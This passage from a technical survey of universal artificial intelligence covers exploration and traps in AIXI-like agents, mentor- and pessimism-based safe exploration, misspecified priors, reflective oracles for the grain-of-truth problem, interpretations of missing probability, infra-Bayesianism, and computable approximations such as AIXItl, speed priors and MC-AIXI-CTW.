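Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of several of these agents. Most of the experiments used a maze of 10 by 10 tiles with one dispenser, which gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent on it. The agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It saw only which of the neighbouring tiles were walls. It used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead with 600 simulated futures. The results are averages over 50 runs.

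The AIXI-like agent had one of two hypothesis classes. With the smaller class, it knew the maze's layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, while with the larger one it was uncertain about every tile. It had practically stopped exploring by about step 150 with either class. It earned significantly more reward with the larger class, and Aslanides and colleagues suggest this is because it had more to learn and so more reason to explore. An agent that sought only information had discovered over 90% of a maze by step 440 in one run, but ignored the dispenser when it found it.

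Thompson sampling did worse than the AIXI-like agent, even though only Thompson sampling has a guarantee. Each draw sent it to wait at a single tile, which is a slow way to search. It could also plan only six steps ahead, so it did nothing useful when the drawn dispenser was further away. The difference shrank when both agents planned ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, because planning for one environment takes less computation than planning for a mixture.

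These results don't contradict the theorem, because the tested agent was far more short-sighted than the one in the proof. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps carry only about 6% of the total weight, and it takes 459 steps to cover 99%.

A suitable bias helped more than extra exploration. In a version where the dispenser always gave a reward, one agent assumed the dispenser was at the first location on its list until the data ruled that out. It did significantly better than the AIXI-like agent with equal weights. The list began near the agent's starting point, so this agent searched nearby tiles thoroughly, while the AIXI-like agent often went deep into the maze too soon.

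### Two doors

The mazes contained no traps. Suppose instead that an agent stands in a hall with two doors. It receives a reward of 0.5 for every step it stays in the hall. Behind one door it will receive 1 at every step forever, and behind the other, 0. It can't return from either, and nothing in the hall shows which door is which.

Let q be the probability that the agent eventually opens the left door, and r the probability that it eventually opens the right one. Neither depends on where the trap is, because the agent sees the same data in both cases until it opens a door. While the agent stays in the hall, its gap is 0.5, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open a door, which means q + r = 1. The agent falls into the trap with probability q if the trap is on the left and r if it is on the right, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. An agent that is safe in both cases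 must have q = r = 0, so it never learns what is behind the doors.

An agent has only its prior knowledge to choose between the doors. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the left door being the good one, it will open that door, and its future then depends on whether its prior was right. Leike uses a version of this example without the hall to show that no agent can keep its regret small in every environment. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start, so it includes the loss from falling into a trap.

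### Trying everything

Opening one of the doors may at least bring lasting reward. Cohen and colleagues consider worlds without that possibility, where the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. They prove that, for any given event, a strongly optimal agent in such a world will with probability 1 either cause the event or permanently lose the opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

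The first step of the proof is to show that a strongly optimal agent must follow every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent follows some plan in such a situation only 50 times in its life. Some computable environment matches the true one until the agent follows the plan there for the 51st time, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent cannot rule this environment out, and if it were the true one, the agent would keep missing a much higher value and so would not be strongly optimal.

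If each attempt at the plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts and zero probability of surviving infinitely many.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. They add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even in worlds that do contain a paradise. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something. Given the theorem, they consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

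The theorem does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, and "incapacitated" covers some harmless cases, such as an agent that has no opportunity to destroy itself because its world contains no dangers. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not fit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

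### Worlds that forgive mistakes

Many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps. Leike uses a condition called recoverability, which concerns two agents. One follows the best policy from the start, and the other follows the worst policy for t steps and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the values they can expect after step t approaches zero as t grows.

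In a recoverable environment, an agent that is optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has an average regret per step that approaches zero. The proof requires positive discount weights that decrease over time, and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than time.

Recoverability also depends on the agent's horizon. As in ergodic processes, a temporary setback remains significant if the horizon is fixed, but matters less and less if the horizon keeps growing.

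This approach relies on the assumption that no action does permanent harm, rather than on a good prior. Cohen and colleagues object that this is much riskier than most simplifying assumptions. Wrongly assuming that noise is normally distributed often makes a program fail only slightly, but wrongly assuming that it can undo every mistake may make it fail catastrophically.

### A period under a teacher

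A teacher could temporarily protect an agent from mistakes it could not recover from. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parents step back, the child should be able to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but do not prove that it works.

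Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies gives some support to the idea that guidance can correct a bad prior, since it shows that AIXI can learn from someone else's exploration. If a dogmatic agent expects to be punished for disobedience, a teacher could make it disobey once, and any reward that followed would refute that expectation. But under another prior, the agent could expect punishment only for disobedience after the teacher has left, which no lesson could test.

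It is also hard to know when to stop teaching. Leike discusses an agent that seeks information until some step t and then acts on what it has learned. This would work if t were late enough, but checking that requires knowing the true environment. Initial teaching depends on a teacher who knows when the agent has seen enough, and on a world that does not change in important ways afterwards.

Some agents also learn badly from behaviour that is not their own. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is not self-optimising, using a game of several moves. Playing 1 on every move gives a reward of 1, starting with 1 and then playing anything else gives 0, and any other first move gives a small reward, say 0.2. Suppose a teacher who starts with 1 completes the sequence only one time in ten. AIQI learns from the teacher's games that starting with 1 gives an average reward of 0.1, so it prefers another first move.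 An agent that models the environment could learn the rules from the same games and plan the whole sequence.

### Deferring to a mentor

If the mentor remains available, nobody has to decide when the agent should take over. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions and their results, the more likely it is to defer.

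Mentee's chance of deferring to its mentor provably falls to zero with probability 1, and its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's policy would achieve, if its effective horizon is bounded and its hypothesis classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting large information gains forever. Once little is left to learn, it correctly predicts what its own policy and the mentor's would each earn, so it would notice if the mentor's were better. A dogmatic prior therefore cannot keep Mentee permanently below its mentor's level.

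Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in 10-by-10 mazes with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent fell in. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

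The agent Mentee relies on a mentor who avoids disasters. The mentor doesn't have to be skilled, or even able to say which actions are dangerous. But the mentor only makes Mentee's exploration safe. Mentee can still draw a wrong conclusion from what it has seen and enter a trap while trying to collect reward.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent guards against its own wrong conclusions by judging each plan by the worst outcome it still finds plausible. In the hall with two doors, such an agent values both doors at 0 and stays where it is unless a mentor takes over and opens one. A maximin forecaster with no restriction on the possible sequences learns nothing, but a pessimistic agent can learn from a mentor's actions.

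*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent still does at least as well as its mentor. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent also avoids causing any event that has never happened before and belongs to a complexity class chosen in advance, which is a set of events that a program with limited resources can recognise. The designer does not have to define which events are bad, because a new kind of disaster is unprecedented by definition. The result does not assume a finite number of states or a world without traps.

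The same caution rules out unprecedented good events, so the agent will not make a discovery that requires causing something entirely new. It also does not protect against kinds of harm that have already occurred. The agent is an idealisation that a computer can run only with very simple hypothesis classes. Instead of a good prior, the agent needs a mentor whose past actions were acceptable and would still be acceptable if the agent repeated them.

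## What happens when the true world is outside the prior?

The convergence proofs for Bayesian agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. If this assumption is false, a Bayesian agent can become certain of a false hypothesis. The assumption fails for AIXI itself in a world that contains another AIXI. Researchers have tried enlarging the class to include worlds with such agents, and using hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

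### The closest wrong hypothesis

Statisticians call a prior misspecified if it rules out the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and an agent considers only two equally weighted hypotheses, 0.5 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.5 by 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 0.5.

Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it, the posterior for independent data concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. For a coin with true probability p and a hypothesis q, the relative entropy is

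D = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent's prior includes only the hypotheses 0.5 and 0.8. Compared with predicting from the true probability, using 0.5 adds an average log loss of about 0.020 nats per flip, and using 0.8 adds about 0.105 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The log odds in favour of 0.5 therefore grow by about 0.085 nats per flip on average, and the agent approaches certainty that the probability is 0.5.

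The dominance bound still holds, so the agent's total loss is at most one bit more than if it had always predicted with probability 0.5. But it loses about 0.029 bits per flip more than someone who knows the true probability, and the total difference grows without limit as the flips continue.

Relative entropy differs from ordinary distance. A coin with a bias of 0.655 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.5 on the number line, but the agent would still settle on 0.5. It would settle on 0.8 only if the bias were above about 0.661.

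If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent can become very confident in one of them for no good reason. Suppose a coin is fair, and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 flips, the agent has more than a one-in-three chance of favouring one hypothesis by at least a million to one. Its favourite will keep changing as the flips continue. With a continuous range of hypotheses, the posterior can favour some equally close hypotheses over others. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that it concentrates on those that, roughly, have the most neighbouring hypotheses that fit nearly as well.

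Large hypothesis classes can make this problem worse. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an earlier result by Peter Grünwald and John Langford for an infinite-dimensional class. The class contains so many bad hypotheses that the posterior forever keeps most of its weight on one or another of them, even though the class contains a better one.

When an agent acts, its behaviour helps determine which hypothesis is closest. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior follows the hypotheses closest to the data produced by the agent's past actions, and that these actions need not converge. Suppose two levers each pay 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent believes that one pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, without knowing which is which. When it pulls the left lever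 it usually gets nothing, so it comes to favour the right one. The right lever also usually pays nothing, so the agent comes to favour the left again. It switches back and forth forever, always expecting the lever it pulls to pay at least half the time.

### Why AIXI is outside its own class

AIXI's prior covers computable environments, but AIXI is not computable. A world where another AIXI's actions affect the agent's observations is therefore generally outside its hypothesis class. Using a computable agent and a smaller class does not solve the problem, because a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environments it considers.

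Game theorists met this difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game and update their beliefs about each other. If each player's prior gives positive weight, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. But each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, so the grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

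*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The players' priors cover a class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies will cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, then defect first. This response is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it can become worthwhile to cooperate again after a defection to see whether the opponent forgives. No strategy in the class does this, so a player who responds this way is outside the opponent's prior, which therefore lacks a grain of truth.

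### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

The solution by Leike and colleagues gives every agent and environment access to a reflective oracle. A program can query it on whether a program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer. T may also query the oracle.

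The oracle's random answers prevent the contradiction that Putnam's diagonal argument relies on. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

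Some programs never produce an output, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs. This turns every semimeasure in the class into a proper probability distribution. Leike and colleagues then prove two things:

- The Bayesian mixture of all environments in the class is itself in the class.
- For every environment in the class, some optimal policy can be computed with the oracle.

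To see why the second holds, suppose an agent has two actions with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle breaks the tie, whereas an ordinary program that only approximates the values could never confirm that they were exactly equal.

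A Bayesian agent with a prior over this class can therefore give positive weight to worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. The class also includes every computable environment.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate it in the limit, as with the predictions of Solomonoff induction. The program searches through partial oracles that answer only the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It checks each partial oracle by running the programs that the questions are about for k steps. If the partial oracle is consistent with those runs, the program extends it. Otherwise, the program goes back and tries another.

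### Learning to play against equals

An agent whose prior has a grain of truth can still play badly if that prior is dogmatic. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues consider players who do not know these rules. One dogmatic prior makes player 1 repeat the sequence heads, heads, tails, and another makes player 2 always choose heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but would win all of them by always choosing heads. Neither player improves, because each expects to lose reward permanently if it departs from its routine. In every computable game, if the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

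In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) point out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct a mixture strategy that belongs to the oracle-computable class and gives positive weight to every strategy in it. In a repeated game where each player knows its own payoffs and uses this mixture as its belief about the others, ordinary Bayesian players almost surely come close to a Nash equilibrium. The players need neither Thompson sampling nor the knowledge that their opponents are Bayesian.

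In matching pennies, very short-sighted players end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising, because a Bayesian never needs to randomise. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such convergence fails if we add a small random real number to each payoff. Players randomise only when their two options are exactly equal, and the added numbers make a tie have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle's treatment of programs that never halt can make the options exactly equal.

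The proof requires all players to use the same reflective oracle, and many such oracles exist. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest that members of a common culture might share something similar. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still describes the search for a general and natural class as open. The theorems show that a very large class with a grain of truth exists, but independently designed agents have no obvious way to agree on the oracle that defines it.

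### Agents that predict themselves

The agents discussed so far treat their own policy as separate from the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis instead describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, so its actions can be evidence about other agents.

This matters when two copies of a program play a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player 0. An agent that believes its copy will make the same choice with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1−q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7. Classical game theory recommends defection for every q because it treats the copy's choice as fixed. The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates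 each action by the outcomes the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action.

The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others. The paper also uses reflective oracles to construct a class that has a grain of truth and contains all computable universes. Under a universal prior over this class, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

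The equilibrium is subjective, so the agent's beliefs about actions it has never tried may still be wrong, as they may be for AIXI.

### Does missing probability mean death or ignorance?

Semimeasures can leave some probability unassigned. A reflective oracle assigns the remainder, but AIXI's usual definition does not, so we have to decide what the missing probability means.

The probabilities that AIXI's prior assigns to the next percept can sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), interprets the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, since without a new percept it cannot act again. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if it might enter a permanent state with a reward of 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter (2025), suggests that the shortfall can equally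 well represent ignorance about what comes next. The agent then values a policy by the worst case among all probability distributions that make up the shortfall.

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before it pays. Rewards at successive steps count 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2. We can compare their two readings with Solomonoff's rescaling, which ignores the missing probability:

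| Meaning of the missing probability | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst case assumed | 1 | 4/3 |
| None, after rescaling | 1 | 2 |

An agent that interprets the gap as death always chooses action 1. An agent that interprets it as ignorance always chooses action 2, because it expects a reward of 1 at every later step even in the worst case. The two interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst case is then a reward of 0 forever.

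Under the death reading, subtracting a constant from every reward can also change which action the agent prefers. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always choosing action 1 is now worth −2 and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers action 2, which may kill it. If the probabilities added up to one, subtracting a constant would not change the agent's preference. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are not negative, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

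They also show that, along the path AIXI actually takes, its estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it has not taken.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death. They add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The choice of how to interpret missing probability is therefore a further assumption in AIXI's design, and the data cannot settle it.

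### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In 2020, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor presented infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* as a way to learn without assuming realizability. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent deliberately assigns no probabilities to the distributions within a set. Instead, it applies the maximin rule within each set, valuing a policy by its worst expected result there.

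Suppose an agent may bet on each bit of a sequence. A correct bet pays 1.1, a wrong one costs 1, and declining pays 0. Every even-numbered bit is 1. An opponent predicts the agent's bets and sets each odd-numbered bit to the opposite value. A Bayesian agent that assumes the bits do not depend on its bets always gives one of the two values a probability of at least 1/2, so it expects to gain at least 0.05 by betting on that value. It therefore bets on every odd-numbered bit and loses 1 each time.

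An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "even-numbered bits are 1, and odd-numbered bits can be anything". It then bets only on the even-numbered bits. The hypothesis is true even though it doesn't model the opponent, who may be far more complex than the agent.

If an agent updates a set of distributions only by applying Bayes' rule to each, it might abandon a plan that it was right to choose, because the worst distribution for what remains may not be the worst for the whole plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian rule prevents this. For each distribution, the agent also stores the expected reward from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out, and includes that reward when it looks for the worst case. If every hypothesis contains only one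 distribution, the rule becomes ordinary Bayesian updating.

Aryal and colleagues built the first reinforcement-learning program of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary agents in a test where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached. It also chose the better-paying option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars behind.

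The theory still assumes that the hypothesis class contains a true hypothesis. This is weaker than realizability, because a true hypothesis may leave most of the world unspecified, but what it does specify must be correct. A designer could guarantee a true hypothesis by including "anything may happen", but an agent with only that hypothesis would decline every bet in the example and learn nothing, like the unrestricted maximin forecaster. The designer must therefore still guess which regularities the world has.

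The standard of success is also lower. Kosoy and Pathak study a game in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and an adversary picks any outcome distribution the true hypothesis allows. They measure regret against the best reward the hypothesis guarantees. If one action guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and another guarantees 0.3 but happens to pay 0.9, a learner that earns 0.4 per round has no regret.

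Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm for a version with linear rewards and constraints. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Its total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round approaches zero. They also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P equals NP.

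## How does limited computing force an agent to use heuristics?

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly. Researchers have proposed several computable substitutes, each of which makes the problem smaller by assuming more about the world or about good behaviour. Rules for deciding where to search first are also biases, because each suits some problems better than others. Learners with limited computing can still have guarantees, but these depend on similar assumptions.

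### How incomputable are Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are beyond what an ordinary program can solve. Solving problems at its higher levels requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

| Level | What a program can do | Example |
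|---|---|---|
| Computable | calculate the answer as precisely as we like, then stop | a nearly optimal policy for a known, computable environment |
| Approximable from below | produce rising estimates that approach the answer | the universal prior's probability for a string |
| Limit-computable | produce estimates that eventually settle, with no sign of when | the predictions of Solomonoff induction |
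| One level higher | produce such estimates only with the help of a halting oracle | predictions from Gács's version of the universal prior, on some reference machines |

Gács's version ranks higher because it drops every program that stops printing. This requires knowing which programs print forever, which is harder than knowing which ones halt.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approximate it and it would be useless as a guide for practical research. They prove that AIXI with an unlimited lifetime is not limit-computable under its usual definition.

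Two actions may have exactly the same value. A program that approximates the values may then switch between the two actions forever as its estimates change. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best avoids this, because it can keep its current choice until another action looks clearly better.

The other reason is that the usual definition counts rewards only in futures where the percepts never end, so it depends, like Gács's prior, on which programs print for ever. Leike and Hutter instead count each reward as it arrives, weighted by the probability of getting that far. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit-computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also gives a limit-computable version of the exploring agent BayesExp.

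Legg proves that a computable predictor cannot be both very general and simple. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction produces a sequence that the predictor fails to predict, and the program for that sequence is hardly longer than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Legg also shows that mathematics cannot help us find the most powerful predictors, because although they exist, beyond a certain level no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg suggests considering only sequences whose next symbol takes a limited time to compute.

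### AIXItl: searching for programs that can prove their worth

The simplest way to limit AIXI is to keep only environments with short, fast programs and then check every possible future. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* rejects this approach because it would plan by brute force. In chess, for example, the resulting agent would be guaranteed to beat only players that search every line of play, and such players are very weak when they must move in a reasonable time.

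AIXItl searches through policies instead. It considers every program of up to l bits that chooses an action within t steps, whatever method the program uses. Each program also states how much reward it expects, and AIXItl follows the one that expects the most. A bad program could simply claim a huge reward, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overstate their value:

1. Before it starts acting, AIXItl writes out every string of a fixed length P and checks whether it is a valid proof about some program. The proof must show that the program never claims more than its expected reward under the universal prior.
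2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
3. At each time step, it runs all of these programs on the history so far. If a program does not answer within t steps, its claim counts as 0.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl acts on the highest claimed value that can be proved for any program within its limits on program length, running time and proof length. Some programs with provable claims come as close as we like to AIXI's value, so AIXItl should approach AIXI as these limits increase.

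To choose each action, AIXItl runs about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, each for up to t steps, which takes about t × 2ˡ steps in total. If l is 100, enough for about 12 characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. If each may take 1,000 steps and the computer performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, AIXItl needs about 40 million years to choose one action, and every further bit of program length doubles that time. The search for proofs of up to P bits takes about P² × 2ᴾ steps, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. If P is 1,000, the number of steps has 308 digits.

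Even with a fast enough computer, AIXItl would rely on the assumption that good behaviour comes from short, fast programs that can justify what they do. A chess program may play very well without being able to prove anything about its expected reward. Another program's estimate of its expected reward may be correct but have no proof, or only a very long one. AIXItl may also switch programs partway through a strategy that the new program cannot continue.

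A bad prior is also still a problem, because the proofs concern expected reward under the universal prior. If that prior is dogmatic, a program that departs from the favoured policy must report a low expected reward to avoid overestimating it, so AIXItl has a reason to choose a program that follows the policy.

### Speed priors: assuming that the world is quick to compute

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. It reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it together with a variant of their own:

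S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p takes to print x) over all programs p that print x.

In this variant, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. For example, a 10-bit program that runs for about a million steps has the same weight as a 20-bit program that runs for about a thousand. Schmidhuber's prior is similar, but each extra bit of length reduces the weight as much as two doublings of the running time.

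Under a speed prior, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. An agent that uses this prior therefore assumes that its data probably come from a fast process.

If that is true, the predictor loses little compared with Solomonoff induction. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. Its weight in Filan and colleagues' variant is 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so by the usual dominance argument the total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. Over a million symbols, the predictor can therefore make at most about 140 wrong guesses, compared with 100 under a universal prior that gives the program a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The variant's limit grows with the length of the sequence, but only logarithmically.

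For random processes, Filan and colleagues require that a program can calculate the probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If a predictor that knows the true process has an expected loss of L over n symbols, their variant loses at most

2D + 2√(L × D)

more, where D grows in proportion to log n. They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior, but that prior takes less time to compute:

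| | Filan and colleagues' variant | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Proved to predict | random processes with probabilities computable in polynomial time | deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time |
| Time needed on any data, at most | doubly exponential | exponential |
| Time needed on data from a polynomial-time program, at most | exponential | polynomial |

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on all data. If either could, the sequence that Putnam's method builds against it would also be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong.

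An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but its user has to choose in advance how much time the true process may take, and the method has no guarantee for any process that takes longer. A speed prior covers every polynomial time limit at once, but the tradeoff is that it takes longer than any of those limits on some data.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: assuming that the recent past is enough

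*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. This agent has a much smaller hypothesis class than AIXI and runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting (CTW), and replaces the search through all futures with random samples.

Context-tree weighting predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A hypothesis is a tree of contexts. The simplest tree ignores the past and gives every bit the same chance of being 1. A larger tree might use one chance after a 0 and another after a 1, or look back several bits in some cases and only one bit in others. The learner estimates the chance for each context separately, using a rule close to Laplace's. After a zeros and b ones in a context, the estimated probability of a 1 is

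(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

The prior favours small trees. To describe a tree, we write a 1 wherever it splits and a 0 wherever it stops, leaving out the 0 at the maximum depth because the tree has to stop there. A tree with a k-bit description has a prior of 2⁻ᵏ. For example, suppose a tree splits on the last bit and then, only if that bit was 0, on the bit before it. With a maximum depth of three, its description is 10100, so its prior is 2⁻⁵, or 1/32.

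If the maximum depth is one, there are two trees, each with a prior of 1/2. Suppose that after an initial 0, the next ten bits alternate, starting with 1. The tree without contexts gives these bits a probability of about 0.00024, while the tree that splits on the last bit gives them about 0.061. The second tree's posterior probability is therefore over 99%, and the mixture gives a probability of about 0.915 that the next bit is a 1.

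With a maximum depth of six there are already about 210 billion trees. But the trees share most of their contexts, so the algorithm does not have to consider them one by one. At each context it mixes two possibilities in equal parts:

weighted probability = ½ × (probability if the tree stops here) + ½ × (weighted probability after a further 0 × weighted probability after a further 1).

The value at the root is exactly the Bayesian mixture over all the trees. Each new bit changes only the values for contexts that match the recent past, so at depth six the algorithm updates seven numbers. For the agent, Veness and colleagues write every observation and reward as a string of bits and use a separate tree for each bit. Actions appear in the contexts, but the agent doesn't predict them.

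The agent also needs a shortcut for planning. With four actions and 16 possible percepts, the next six steps can go 64⁶, or about 69 billion, ways. Rather than evaluate them all, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from its mixture and records how much reward followed each action. It mostly samples actions that have done well so far but occasionally tries neglected ones. Its estimates approach the true values under the mixture as the number of samples grows, but with few samples it may miss a plan that yields reward only after a precise series of moves.

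Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the board. With enough experience, it played most of the small games almost perfectly. It also improved at Pac-Man but remained far from perfect.

They also prove that the agent's predictions converge if the trees are deep enough and the next percept always depends in the same way on only a fixed number of recent steps. The total expected squared error then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The agent cannot represent a world in which opening a door has consequences a thousand steps later, unless its recent observations still show that the door is open.

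A context tree can have difficulty even with patterns that fit within its maximum depth. Suppose each bit is a copy of the bit 20 places earlier. A short program can express this rule, but a context tree must also split on the 19 bits in between. At a maximum depth of 20, the tree's description has 1,048,575 bits, and the learner must estimate probabilities separately for more than a million contexts. The universal prior and the tree prior both favour short descriptions, but the universal prior measures the length of programs, while the tree prior measures the length of tree descriptions.

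### Search methods are biases too

An agent that cannot examine every option has to choose which ones to examine. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a no-free-lunch theorem for this problem. A search method looks for the highest value of an unknown function by testing points one at a time, and it may use earlier results to choose the next point. If all functions are equally likely and no method tests the same point twice, every method does equally well on average by every measure of performance.

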